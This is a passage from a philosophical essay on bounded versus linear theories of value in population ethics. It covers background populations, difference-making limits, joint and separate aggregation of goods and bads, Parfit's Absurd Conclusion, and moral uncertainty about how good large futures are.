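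These theories don't guarantee an upper limit either. As on the average view, value can grow without end if one being's wellbeing can keep growing with its resources. If there is a limit to how well a life can go, Common-sense utopia has more than enough people, and its score is its average wellbeing as a fraction of the highest average a large population could reach. Under these theories, extra scale can't make up for poor use of resources, so a civilisation that fills every galaxy with lives at 1% of the best level scores 0.01.

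### Why the limit would be there

If value has an upper limit, some number of stars, lives or kinds of good things must take a future halfway to it, whereas total utilitarianism needs no such number. It would be strange if morality held that a trillion people are very good but that any more hardly matter.

Under the function 1 − 2^(−r/h), the value of h can also determine which option is better. Suppose a civilisation can either secure ten billion stars for certain or take a gamble with a 50% chance of a trillion stars and a 50% chance of extinction. If h is a billion stars, the safe option is worth 0.999 and the gamble 0.5. If h is a trillion, the safe option is worth 0.007 and the gamble 0.25. Two people who both accept this function can therefore disagree as sharply as people who hold different theories.

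A defender of an upper limit can answer that other moral views contain unexplained numbers too. Someone who values both freedom and happiness needs a rate of exchange between them, and critical-level views need a critical level. People accept that these numbers are vague without giving up the values. This is a fair answer to the objection that an unexplained limit is odd, but it gives no reason to choose a low limit over a high one. The argument from variety gives a better basis for choosing, because people might be able to investigate how many different good lives are possible, at least once they had settled how different two lives must be.

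### Whom a limit favours

A limit can also distort decisions when people are unsure who else matters or exists. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* argues that on the average view and several related ones, the tiny chance that nobody else exists can determine what a person should do. Suppose that giving up one unit of your own wellbeing would give 1,000 units to others, and that 100 billion people have ever lived. If the others are real, the sacrifice raises the average by about one hundred-millionth of a unit. If only you exist, it lowers the average by one unit. The sacrifice is therefore a mistake on the average view if the probability that you are alone is above roughly 1 in 100 million. The variable-value theory with h at ten billion avoids this result because it gives almost no value to a world with a single inhabitant.

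Bounded functions of total wellbeing have a similar problem with beings whose moral status is uncertain. Suppose that ten billion humans certainly matter and that there is an even chance that a trillion animals matter just as much. Value is 1 − 2^(−r/h), where r is the number of good lives and h is ten billion. If the animals matter, the world is so close to the limit that a small benefit counts for only 4 × 10^-31 of what it would in an empty world. If they don't, it counts for half of what it would in an empty world. Helping one human therefore has an expected weight of 0.25, while giving the same help to each of a billion animals has a combined expected weight of 2 × 10^-22. On a linear view, helping the animals would be 500 million times better than helping the human.

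The property that protected this function from the Egyptology objection works only when the existing value is the same whichever way a decision turns out. It does not help here, because the animals' status affects both how much value already exists and whether helping them does any good. Linear views have the opposite fault, since beings that are unlikely to have moral status take priority over everyone else if there are enough of them.

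Raising the limit removes the bias. With h at a trillion lives, helping the billion animals counts more than 300 million times as much as helping the human. But a higher limit also lowers the score of any modest future, so this objection is hardest for the people who most want a low limit. MacAskill's theory may avoid much of it, because animals that differ from humans would add value in other parts of the map and leave the value of human lives unchanged.

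## Whether the limit applies to the universe or to our part of it

The scores so far cover only what humanity produces. On the function 1 − 2^(−r), Common-sense utopia scores 0.5 because the count r starts at zero. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, other civilisations may already have raised r far above zero, and humanity's stars add to that count.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a limit on value most naturally applies to the whole universe, and they argue that this makes most bounded views linear in practice. On leading cosmological theories, the universe is far larger than the part astronomers can observe and may be infinite, so it very probably contains a vast number of alien civilisations. Humanity can then change the universe's total value only by a tiny proportion. If value rises towards its limit along a smooth curve, a short enough stretch of that curve is nearly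 straight. If everything humanity could achieve fits within such a stretch, each extra star used well adds almost as much value as the last, and a future has to use most of the stars humanity can reach well to come close to the best.

### Average views in a crowded universe

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a similar result for several theories of population. The background population is everyone who will exist whatever the decision-maker chooses, such as past animals and distant aliens. If it has Z members with average wellbeing c, adding n people with wellbeing w changes the overall average by n(w − c)/(n + Z). When Z is much larger than n, the denominator is about the same for every option, so an average utilitarian ranks the options by n(w − c). This is the critical-level view with c as the critical level, and it is linear in the number of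 people. Variable-value theories converge on the same view. Many egalitarian theories converge on views that give priority to the worse off, which are also linear in numbers.

In one of their examples, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1 face a 50% risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10^17 future people from living at a wellbeing of 2. The background population has an average wellbeing of zero. The table shows how much wellbeing an average utilitarian would have each living person give up to lower that risk by one in a billion.

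| Background population | Worthwhile sacrifice per person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 |
| 10^13 | 0.000004 |
| 10^20 | 0.02 |

The last figure is almost exactly what the critical-level view recommends.

Earth's past animals may be enough to have this effect. By conservative estimates, 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and 5 × 10^20 vertebrates have lived in the past 500 million years. Suppose these animals' average wellbeing was zero, and that people in Common-sense utopia live as well as people in the best feasible future. With 5 × 10^18 people over its whole history, the utopia scores 88% on the average view if only mammals count, but 1% if all vertebrates do. Weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons cuts the background to about 10^13, and the utopia's score rises to almost 100%.

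Life elsewhere could make the background much larger. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that the universe is at least 154 times the size of the part humanity could reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99% of that life is out of reach. But they call the existence of alien civilisations "entirely speculative" and are much more confident about the animals.

The theorems also require finite populations and a background that keeps the same average wellbeing as it grows or, for egalitarian theories, the same distribution of wellbeing. How large the background must be depends on the options and the theory. Variable-value theories have no general threshold, because for any population size, some such theory matches total utilitarianism up to that size. For gambles, the background must be certain to be large enough.

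Convergence can also produce a linear view that few people would welcome. If the background consists mostly of aliens with superb lives, the critical level is very high. A human utopia whose members live slightly less well than the aliens would then make the universe worse, and a larger utopia would make it even worse.

### Two functions that react differently

Moorhouse and MacAskill assume only that the value function is smooth and that each addition is worth less than the one before. Two bounded functions with those properties give opposite results. Let B be the number of stars that other civilisations use well, r the number that humanity uses well, and x = B + r. Both functions reach half the limit when x = h.

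The first function is x/(x + h). The value of humanity's contribution is the value of the total minus the value of the background:

(B + r)/(B + r + h) − B/(B + h) = hr / ((B + h)(B + r + h))

Apart from a constant factor, this equals r/(r + B + h). The background therefore moves humanity's halfway point from h to B + h. When B is much larger than the number of stars within reach, humanity can never get near that point, so value is linear in practice.

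The second function is 1 − 2^(−x/h), and with it humanity's contribution is worth:

2^(−B/h) × (1 − 2^(−r/h))

As with the ancient Egyptians, the background shrinks every possible contribution by the same factor, so the halfway point stays at h. The table sets h at one star and assumes the best feasible future uses all 10^22 reachable stars. Its last row assumes that the universe is 154 times the size of the reachable part and that other civilisations use every star beyond our reach.

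| Stars that others use well (B) | Utopia's score with x/(x + 1) | Stars needed for a mostly-great future with x/(x + 1) | Utopia's score with 1 − 2^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10^6 | 10^-6 | 10^6 | 0.5 |
| 10^22 | 2 × 10^-22 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 × 10^24 | 10^-22 | 5 × 10^21 | 0.5 |

The two functions differ in how fast their slopes fall. On the first, the slope changes less and less over any given distance as the total grows. On the second, with h at one star, ten more stars cut the slope to about a thousandth of its previous value, however many stars came before. So the slope is nearly constant across humanity's contribution only if that contribution is small compared with the distance over which the slope changes, and being a small proportion of the total isn't enough.

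The argument therefore works only if h is much larger than the number of reachable stars or the function becomes closer to linear as the total grows. In the first case, value is linear in practice even if humanity is alone.

Tarsney and Thomas found a close parallel in geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, which ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies the wellbeing of the person in place k by β^k, where β is between 0 and 1. Adding a million background people who rank between two others multiplies the better-off person's weight, relative to the worse-off person's, by β^1,000,000. As the background grows, the weights become more unequal, so the theory never converges on a sum in which each person's wellbeing counts by a fixed formula. In the limit, it gives absolute priority to the worse off. If the weights instead level off above zero, the theory converges on total utilitarianism.

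Among smooth functions with an upper limit, only those of the second form escape the Egyptology objection in every choice between gambles. Using one to exclude ancient Egyptians from a decision also excludes aliens, so a view that sets a low limit on the value of the whole universe is still easygoing about good futures. The drawback, which Russell identified, is that the function is fanatical about avoiding bad futures.

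### If the universe might be empty

Even with x/(x + h), the argument needs more than a high probability that the universe is full. Suppose someone sets h at one star, is 99% sure that other civilisations use 1.5 × 10^24 stars well, and gives a 1% chance to there being no other civilisations. If the universe is full, gaining every reachable star adds about 4 × 10^-27 to its value. If it is empty, the same gain adds almost 1. The 1% case therefore accounts for nearly all of the expected gain, and Common-sense utopia scores 0.5, the same as if humanity were certainly alone. The chance of an empty universe would have to fall to about 1 in 10^26 before the score dropped noticeably.

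This is why Tarsney and Thomas require certainty about the background when they extend their result to gambles. If past animals count, they come close to providing that certainty for average utilitarianism, but not for a low limit on the universe's total value, because all past life on Earth has used only part of one star's lifetime.

Few people who want an easygoing view would be happy to reach it by setting priorities as if humanity were alone while believing that it almost certainly is not. An average utilitarian who acts on the tiny chance that nobody else exists is in the same position. Uncertainty about aliens therefore blocks the conclusion that value is linear in practice under a low universe-wide limit, but it also gives people a new reason to reject such limits.

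### Limiting the difference humanity makes

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people looking for an easygoing view should instead apply a low limit to the difference humanity makes. On this view, r is the function's only input, so what happens elsewhere doesn't affect the result, whether the function is r/(r + h) or 1 − 2^(−r/h).

The difference someone makes has to be measured against a baseline. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) defines the difference a person makes as how much better the outcome is than it would be if that person did nothing, and grants only for the sake of argument that "doing nothing" is clear enough to serve as the baseline. For humanity as a whole, extinction is a natural baseline. But if aliens would settle the nearby galaxies after humans died out, some of the good that humans do there would have happened anyway.

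It also matters whether the limit applies to the good one person does or to what humanity achieves. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor, Evie, who can spend $1,000 on a health programme that will probably do some good, or on work with perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing human extinction. If she puts a low limit on the good she does herself, she will choose the health programme, because no success could make up for such a small chance. A limit on what humanity achieves gives her no such reason, because survival could bring most of the value the future can have, and her $1,000 would only have to raise the chance of survival slightly.

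### Why such views violate stochastic dominance

A limit on the difference humanity makes can lead people to choose a stochastically dominated option, one with no better chance than another option of reaching any level of total value and a worse chance of reaching some. In an example adapted from Greaves and colleagues, a coin toss decides how many stars a distant civilisation uses well, and humanity has to choose between A and B before the toss.

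| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Distant civilisation | 10 | 0 |
| Humanity adds with A | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity adds with B | 0 | 21 |
| Universe's total with A | 20 | 10 |
| Universe's total with B | 10 | 21 |

Both options give a 50% chance that the universe ends up with 10 good stars. Otherwise it has 20 with A and 21 with B, so B stochastically dominates A. But someone who applies 1 − 2^(−r) to humanity's difference values A at 0.999 and B at 0.5, and so chooses A. Anyone who applies an increasing function to the universe's total, with or without a limit, chooses B. MacAskill accepts that this kind of example counts against difference-making views with an upper limit.

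The coin could stand for a real uncertainty about whether other civilisations have already settled the galaxies around us. If they have, trying to expand would achieve nothing. A plan to stay on a few nearby stars would work either way. Expansion would then fail in exactly the cases where the universe already contained the most good.

The conflict can arise even if our success is unrelated to events elsewhere. In Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument, unrelated uncertainty about the past was enough to make a long shot dominate a safe option, and similar uncertainty about the rest of the universe could do the same. Someone who puts a low limit on the value of the difference humanity makes would still choose the safe option.

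Greaves and colleagues also show that people with such preferences can defeat their own shared aim. Two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small harm, equivalent to, say, 0.1 of a life. The risky one saves either no lives or four, and the risks are linked so that if both donors choose it, exactly one project succeeds. If each donor dislikes risk in the difference he makes, both may choose the safe project and achieve the equivalent of 3.8 lives saved, when both choosing the risky one would have saved four for certain. Donors who cared about the difference they made together would avoid this, but it is hard to say why the group should stop at two donors. It is likewise hard to say why a limit should cover all of humanity and no one else.

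### What defenders can say

Greaves and colleagues claim only that these preferences are not purely benevolent, meaning not purely a matter of wanting the world to be better. They leave open whether other considerations could justify them. One candidate is the wish for a meaningful life. Someone who would rather rescue a drowning child herself than watch a better-placed stranger do it may be seeking meaning in her own life, which is understandable even though her preference does nothing for the child.

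Partiality may be a better defence for a limit on the value of the difference humanity makes. A parent can want a child to have a good life without caring how many other children have good lives, and people might care about humanity's future similarly. It would then be reasonable to be satisfied with Common-sense utopia. But this would explain what humans have reason to want, while how close the utopia comes to the best feasible future is a question about impartial value.

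Another defence is that nobody knows what the rest of the universe contains. A person might therefore count only what is in the region that present actions can affect, a policy that Nick Bostrom called a causal domain restriction. Tarsney and Thomas object that we have a compelling reason to make the whole world better, but not to make one region better while the world gets worse. They also show that the policy can lead people with identical values to work against each other.

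Their example involves two average utilitarians who decide one after the other. The first must create either someone with a wellbeing of 0, who will be gone when the second decides, or someone with a wellbeing of −1, who will still count then. The second must add either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If nobody else counts, one person at 6 gives the higher average. If the person at −1 still counts, three people at 5 give the higher average, 3.5 against 2.5. Creating the person at 0 would therefore lead to an average of 3 and creating the person at −1 to 3.5, so the first creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5. People who use 1 − 2^(−r/h) avoid this conflict, since the good done earlier never changes their ranking of later options.

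### If the universe is infinite

If infinitely many stars elsewhere are in good use, the universe's value is already at its limit by ordinary arithmetic, and nothing humanity does changes it. Linear views have the same problem, because infinity plus 10^22 is still infinity. Someone who thinks the universe is probably infinite but might be finite would then base every decision on the finite cases. If the limit is low, they would rely mostly on the emptiest of those cases.

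To compare infinite worlds that differ only in a finite part, Tarsney and Thomas suggest evaluating that part with the linear theory that emerges as the background B grows. With x/(x + h), humanity's contribution shrinks towards zero as B grows, but the ratios between possible contributions become linear in the limit, so half the stars end up worth exactly half as much as all of them. If the same method is applied to 1 − 2^(−x/h), a low limit on value remains, because the ratios are the same for every finite B. The method is harder to apply to average views, because it isn't clear how to define the average wellbeing of an infinite population.

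Difference-making views avoid these problems as long as humanity can affect only a finite region. But if the universe contains very many civilisations, the collective loss from such views is much greater. Suppose a million civilisations, each in its own region, could swap a one-star utopia for a 10% chance of 10^22 stars, with extinction otherwise. If each limited the value of the difference it makes, with h at one star, all would refuse, and the universe would have a million good stars. If all accepted, about 100,000 would succeed, giving the universe around 10^27 good stars, and the chance that every gamble failed would be less than 1 in 10^45,000. Wilkinson replies to Monton that long shots work out well when many people take them. That would be a strong reason to accept the gamble for anyone who cares about the whole universe, but not for a civilisation that cares only about its own region.

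## Goods and bads counted together or separately

A view that sets a low limit on the difference humanity makes can imply that many good futures come close to the best one, but this depends on how the view treats the suffering and injustice that even a good future may contain.

Goods and bads can both be measured in stars. One star of good is the amount of good that Common-sense utopia achieves, and one star of bad is the amount of suffering and other harm that would cancel it. Let g be the total good in a future, b the total bad, and f a function that flattens towards a limit, such as f(r) = 1 − 2^(−r). There are two simple ways to combine g and b using f.

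- Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the function, so value is f(g − b).
- Separate aggregation applies the function to the goods and to the bads, and then subtracts, so value is f(g) − f(b).

Joint and separate aggregation both give g − b on a linear view, but on a bounded view they can rank futures differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a mixed future, with 10 units of good and 1 of bad, with a pure future that has 5 units of good and no bad. With the value function 1 − 2^(−r), joint aggregation ranks the mixed future higher (0.998 against 0.969), while separate aggregation ranks the pure one higher (0.969 against 0.499). Under separate aggregation, the tenth unit of good adds only 0.001, but the first unit of bad takes away 0.5. Separate aggregation scores the mixed future lower than joint aggregation does whenever the first unit of bad takes away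 more than the tenth unit of good adds. Moorhouse and MacAskill state this condition the wrong way round. They think separate aggregation is the more natural rule.

### One bad star among 10^22

Suppose a civilisation fills all 10^22 reachable stars and makes every one as good as Common-sense utopia, except for a single star of bad. Under separate aggregation, the goods bring the value almost exactly to the limit of 1, and the bads subtract f(1). But f(1) is also the score of Common-sense utopia, which has one star of good and no bads. So a higher score for the utopia means a lower score for the larger civilisation. If the utopia scores at least 0.5, the larger civilisation scores at most 0.5 and is not a mostly-great future.

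With the function 1 − 2^(−r), a future with a vast amount of good and b stars of bad scores 2^(−b), so each additional bad star halves the score. Ten bad stars reduce it to 0.001, and a near-best future can contain at most 0.15 of a bad star. With r/(r + 1), ten bad stars reduce the score slightly less, to 0.09, but one bad star still reduces it to 0.5.

MacAskill compares one part in 10^22 to about four millionths of a cent out of the world's wealth of $400 trillion. If every star system supports 5 × 10^18 lives over its history, one star system's worth of bad among 10^22 systems amounts to one utterly miserable life for every 2,000 systems.

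The table compares joint aggregation with two versions of separate aggregation. In the joint column, the function for net-bad futures mirrors the one for net-good futures, so the lowest possible score is −1. In the last column, bads have no limit, and each bad star subtracts 0.693 so that a very small amount of bad weighs as much as the same amount of good.

| Good stars | Bad stars | Joint | Separate, equal limits | Separate, no limit on bads |
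|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10^22 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^22 − 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 10^22 − 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.001 | −5.9 |
| 9 × 10^21 | 10^21 | 1 | 0 (almost exactly) | −7 × 10^20 |
| 10^21 | 9 × 10^21 | −1 | 0 (almost exactly) | −6 × 10^21 |

If goods and bads are counted separately and have equal limits, they roughly cancel once both are close to those limits, whatever their proportions. A universe that is nine-tenths wonderful and one that is nine-tenths miserable would then both have about the same value as extinction.

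Under the same rule, growth can also lower a civilisation's score. Suppose a civilisation always produces one star of bad for every billion stars it settles. Under separate aggregation with equal limits, its score peaks at almost 1 at about 30 stars, then falls to 0.5 at a billion stars and 0.001 at ten billion. Separate aggregation with a low limit is therefore easygoing about small futures and extremely fussy about large ones. A civilisation that could not get its bads below 1% would score highest at about seven stars.

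### Giving bads more weight

These figures treat happiness and suffering alike, but many people think suffering should count for more. MacAskill estimates in draft work that, given moral uncertainty, bads should get roughly four to ten times as much weight as goods. If bads count four times as much, a future stops being mostly great at 0.19 bad stars and becomes worse than extinction at 0.42, however much good it contains. If they count ten times as much, the thresholds fall to 0.07 and 0.15.

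People disagree about whether ordinary moral judgment supports any such asymmetry. MacAskill has cited a survey in which people's judgments about creating happy and unhappy lives were symmetrical. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* argues that there is popular support for significant asymmetries. The answer affects how strict separate aggregation is, but the one-star problem remains even with perfect symmetry.

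If the badness of suffering has no limit, the result is even harsher. With the straight line in the table's last column, a future stops being mostly great at 0.72 bad stars, and above 1.44 it is worse than extinction however much good it contains.

Raising the limit makes separate aggregation more tolerant of bads but lowers the score of Common-sense utopia. With 1 − 2^(−r/h), a future full of good falls to 0.5 when it contains h bad stars. To tolerate bads in 1% of all reachable stars, h has to be 10^20, and Common-sense utopia then scores about 7 × 10^-21. Using that h for bads and keeping h at 1 for goods would avoid this low score, but a star of misery would then weigh 10^20 times less than a star of happiness, and adding a star of misery to Common-sense utopia would barely lower its score.

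### Parfit's Absurd Conclusion

The problem with capping good but not bad goes back to chapter 18 of Parfit (1984), *Reasons and Persons*. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit considered the view that the value of having more happiness has an upper limit within any period, which he called the Limited Quantity View. It fits a common belief that in a world of several billion people, how well people live matters much more than how many there are.

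Parfit then asked whether the badness of suffering could have a similar limit, and compared two imagined hells. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million people suffer the same agony for fifty years minus a day. Hell Two seems much worse, since it contains almost a million times as much suffering. If the badness of suffering had a limit, past some point it would hardly matter whether more people suffered agony. He found that much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion, so he kept the limit on good and put none on bad.

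If the total value of happiness has a limit but the total badness of suffering does not, the result is what Parfit called the Ridiculous Conclusion. A large enough population would be worse than ten billion people living as people do now, even if all its members lived far better than people do today, provided each had some intense suffering. Once the limit is reached, more happiness adds no value, while more suffering keeps making the outcome worse.

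Parfit's remedy is to offset bads against goods within each life first. An extra life worth living then does not make the world worse, because its happiness makes up for its suffering. Only suffering in lives not worth living counts without limit. This deals with ordinary grief and pain, but one problem remains. Suppose that one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living, and everyone else lives superbly. Parfit compares two ways the same enormous number of people could live.

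- If each ten billion of them live in a different century, the good in every century far outweighs the suffering of one person, so the outcome is very good.
- If they all live in the same century, on Earth-like planets that have joined the Solar System, the good cannot go above one century's limit while the suffering adds up across all of them, so the outcome is very bad.

Only the timing of the lives differs between the two cases. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion and could not believe it. He thought it arose because "badness that could be unlimited must be able to outweigh limited goodness". He would not limit the badness of suffering, so he gave up the limit on good.

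The oddity about timing arises because Parfit's limit applies to each period. A single limit on all of history would give both outcomes the same value, but both would then be very bad. The same thing happens across space. If one person in ten billion is as miserable as the rest are happy, Common-sense utopia has ten such people at any time, and its score barely changes. If every reachable star had a society like it, there would be enough miserable people to populate 10^12 stars. The score would be almost zero with equal limits on goods and bads, and about −7 × 10^11 with no limit on bads.

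*What's really wrong with the Limited Quantity View* (2001) argues that Parfit's argument fails, and raises a different objection to a broad range of utilitarian views, including the Limited Quantity View. Parfit's own alternatives do not entirely avoid the difficulty either. One he considers is that lives below a certain quality add no value, however many there are. A future in which everyone lives just below that level, apart from one miserable person in ten billion, would then be worse than having no future people.

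### What joint aggregation permits

Joint aggregation avoids the one-star problem, because a single bad star still leaves an enormous surplus of good. Any future with a surplus of more than one star is mostly great, and any with a surplus of more than about 3.3 stars is near-best. This rule makes a low limit easygoing. But it also makes a civilisation with 51% of its stars in good use and 49% full of misery practically as good as one with no misery. Giving bads four times the weight of goods lowers the share of stars that can be full of misery in such a civilisation to just under 20%, and giving them ten times the weight lowers it to about 9%.

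In a future like this, relieving suffering barely raises the score. With a surplus of 100 stars, freeing a billion star systems from misery would add less than 10^-30. This conflicts with Parfit's principle that the badness of suffering in a life not worth living "cannot be reduced by the fact that other people are happy". Separate aggregation is consistent with that principle. But if it puts a limit on bads, the suffering of others makes each person's suffering count for less.

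Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on a different problem, which they call scale tipping. Suppose N units of good balance one unit of bad. A future with a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods is then exactly as good as extinction. Adding one Common-sense utopia around one star makes it mostly great. With equal weights, if half the reachable stars are good and half are bad, turning five bad stars into good ones raises the score from 0 to 0.999. It seems strange that so small a change could take a future from worthless to near-best.

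A defender of joint aggregation can reply that the jump follows from accepting that goods and bads cancel. If the goods make up for the bads, the balanced future is as good as an empty universe, so adding a utopia to either should be worth the same. Many people will doubt that half a universe of happiness can make up for half a universe of misery. That doubt also counts against the linear view, which cancels goods and bads in the same way. But on the linear view the extra utopia is worth only 10^-22, so shifting the balance changes the total value very little.

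Joint aggregation also implies a form of the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because it lets goods cancel bads. In Forethought's example, the total view ranks a billion galaxies of bliss below a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering plus a large enough number of lives barely worth living. Joint aggregation counts that second world as near-best too, since enough barely good lives produce a surplus of good over bad. According to the critique of MacAskill, he considers this the strongest objection to his favoured view. Separate aggregation rules out this conclusion, because no number of barely good lives can add more than the limit on goods. For anyone moved mainly by this case, that advantage may outweigh the fussiness of separate aggregation.

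### Should there be a lower limit?

Both rules also have to specify whether there is a limit to how bad a future can be. If there is, adding more bad to a world that is already terrible makes it almost no worse. For example, under separate aggregation with equal limits on good and bad, adding 10^22 bad stars to a world with twenty bad stars and nothing good would lower its value by only about a millionth of the limit. Adding happy lives for about 140,000 people, out of the hundred billion in a utopia, would make up for it.

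Joint aggregation with a lower limit has the same problem with gambles. In a world where bads outweigh goods by twenty stars' worth, the value is so close to the limit of −1 that it can hardly get worse. Under this rule, it would be better to take any gamble with more than a one in a million chance of bringing the balance back to zero, even if failure filled every star with misery.

Counting goods and bads separately has even worse results if the limit on bads is lower than the limit on goods. Suppose bads can subtract at most 0.5 and goods can add up to 1. Ten good stars and a thousand bad ones would then score about +0.5. MacAskill describes the path to that result as absurd, because someone who keeps adding a mixture of many bads and a few goods to an empty world first makes it worse and then, once the bads are near their limit, makes it better.

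Without a lower limit, these problems disappear, but the view becomes fanatical about avoiding bad futures, as Russell showed for 1 − 2^(−r). Suppose joint aggregation uses 1 − 2^(−r) for a surplus of good and subtracts 0.693 for each star of net bad. A universe full of misery then scores about −7 × 10^21. Extinction is better than survival if the chance of that future is more than about 1 in 7 × 10^21, even if survival would otherwise be certain to bring the best feasible future. On a linear view with equal weights, extinction would be better only if the miserable universe were at least as likely as the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that the most plausible easygoing view is also unusually likely to favour extinction.

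How strongly this view favours extinction depends on how large a bad future could be. If no possible dystopia had more than a hundred stars of net misery, it would take a 1.4% chance of the worst one to cancel the best future. MacAskill adds that survival could also be better if aliens would settle this region after humanity died out and were more likely than humans to create a very bad future. Separate aggregation without a lower limit favours extinction even more readily, since a large civilisation with just two bad stars is worse than nothing.

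### Could a civilisation remove nearly all bads?

Separate aggregation sets a very strict condition, but a civilisation might still meet it. Pilots and surgeons have cut some errors to very low rates, and a civilisation that designed its own minds might be able to make intense suffering impossible. People also have ordinary reasons to end suffering, so they might do it without aiming at whatever is best overall. This matters because a view is fussy only if mostly-great futures are improbable. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a civilisation essentially free of bads "a very narrow target", but they do not estimate how likely one is. If most advanced civilisations eliminated suffering as a matter of course, the view would be easygoing despite its strict condition.

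Even Common-sense utopia allows a little suffering among animals and artificial beings. If that suffering amounted to a millionth of the good, it would hardly change the utopia's score. But if the same society existed around every reachable star, the total suffering would be as large as the good in 10^16 star systems. At that scale, a civilisation would have to abolish suffering almost everywhere, not just make it rare, for its future to be nearly the best. A single group that controlled a few star systems and allowed suffering there, perhaps on grounds of autonomy, could take away most of the value of the whole future. So could a group that carried out a threat to create suffering.

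People can also fail to notice what is bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that since the agricultural revolution most people have lived in societies with grave wrongs, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, which often weren't obvious at the time, even to the victims. A future society might own vast numbers of digital beings that enjoy their lives and want to do their work. If owning a being with moral status is wrong in itself, that society would contain an enormous amount of bad that nobody was trying to remove. The same would be true if death is bad in itself and digital beings die whenever someone stops running them.

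The probability of a bad-free future depends partly on what counts as a bad. If only agony counts, removing nearly all of it seems possible, though nobody has a good basis for estimating how likely that is. If ownership, death and inequality count too, a bad-free future is much less likely to come about by default.

### Rules in between

Offsetting bads against goods within each life, as Parfit did, makes the condition easier to meet, because a civilisation no longer has to abolish grief or hard work. It still has to avoid almost all lives not worth living. A more forgiving rule would offset bads against goods within each star system, then apply separate aggregation to the net totals. If one person in ten billion were miserable, every system would have a large surplus of good, and a universe full of such systems would score almost 1.

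The drawback is that value then depends on where people live. Suppose a hundred star systems each consist of 99% good and 1% bad. Every system has a surplus, so the total score is almost 1. If all the miserable people moved into one system and everyone's life went exactly as before, there would be 99 good systems and one bad one, and the score would fall to 0.5. This is the Absurd Conclusion with places instead of centuries. Offsetting within lives avoids this problem, because moving suffering from one life to another changes how well those lives go.

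The theory of variety in Forethought's draft instead divides experiences by kind. It counts good and bad experiences separately within each kind and, by default, treats them symmetrically. In the earlier example with 10^24 kinds of life, each halfway to its limit after one life, one star of misery takes away at most 2.5 millionths of the total. Common-sense utopia adds no more than that either, so the rule tolerates bads but no longer gives the utopia a high score. Larger amounts of misery can still matter a great deal. With one miserable life in every ten billion across all reachable stars, the misery would cancel nearly all the good if the miserable lives were as varied as the happy ones, but almost none of it if they were all alike.

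That result depends on treating varied suffering as worse than uniform suffering, which some readers of Forethought's draft found implausible. MacAskill weakly shares the intuition that a variety of tortures is worse than the same torture repeated, but he leaves open how the theory should handle bads. One variant treats all suffering as a single kind, so variety makes it no worse. All bads then add up to one total, and how much a single bad star matters depends on how much suffering it takes to bring that total halfway to its limit.

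## Moral uncertainty between linear and bounded views

Linear and bounded views both face serious objections, so a careful person may have some credence, or degree of confidence, in each. Suppose this person must choose between Common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. On the linear view, the gamble is 10^21 times as good as the utopia. On the bounded function 1 − 2^(−r), the utopia is five times as good as the gamble (0.5 against 0.1). To weigh these verdicts, the person needs to compare how bad it would be to choose the utopia if value is linear with how bad it would be to gamble if value is bounded.

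The numbers each view assigns don't settle how to compare stakes between views. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leave the unit of each view's scale open, so doubling every number on the linear view changes none of its recommendations. Giving extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1 on every view is a convention, and it doesn't show that the gap between them matters equally on each. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that economists have the same problem when comparing people's preferences. For example, Alice's and Bob's separate choices don't show whether her preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as his for beer over vodka.

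### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The most popular rule for moral uncertainty is to multiply an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons to choose it if that theory is true. For the views compared here, this is the option's value on that theory. The rule treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about ordinary facts, such as the weather. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, argues for it.

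The rule needs a common scale for the two views, and the choice of scale can determine which option is better. If Common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 on both views, the best feasible future is worth 5 × 10^21 on the linear view and 1 on the bounded one, and the gamble is better if credence in the linear view is above about 8 in 10^22. If the best feasible future is instead worth the same on both views, the gamble is better only if credence in the linear view is above 80%.

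The first scale produces fanaticism across theories, where a theory that someone thinks is almost certainly false determines what they should do. This resembles fanaticism about tiny probabilities within one theory, with credence in place of probability. A defender could say that unlikely possibilities with high stakes should influence decisions, as the risk of a house fire does. But on this scale, views with even higher stakes would in turn outweigh the linear view. If value grows with the square of the number of stars, the best feasible future is worth 5 × 10^43, so a one in a billion credence in that view would outweigh near-certainty in the linear one.

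Some philosophers deny that value can be compared across moral theories. John Broome thinks most theories of value measure it in units that cannot be compared, so expected value can rarely help with uncertainty between them.

### Three views and two options

Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example that assigns a credence of one third to each of three utilitarian views. The first is linear for both good and bad futures. The second has an upper and a lower limit on value. The third has the same upper limit but no lower one, and aggregates goods and bads jointly. The example uses 0.0001 as the value of Common-sense utopia in place of a much smaller number.

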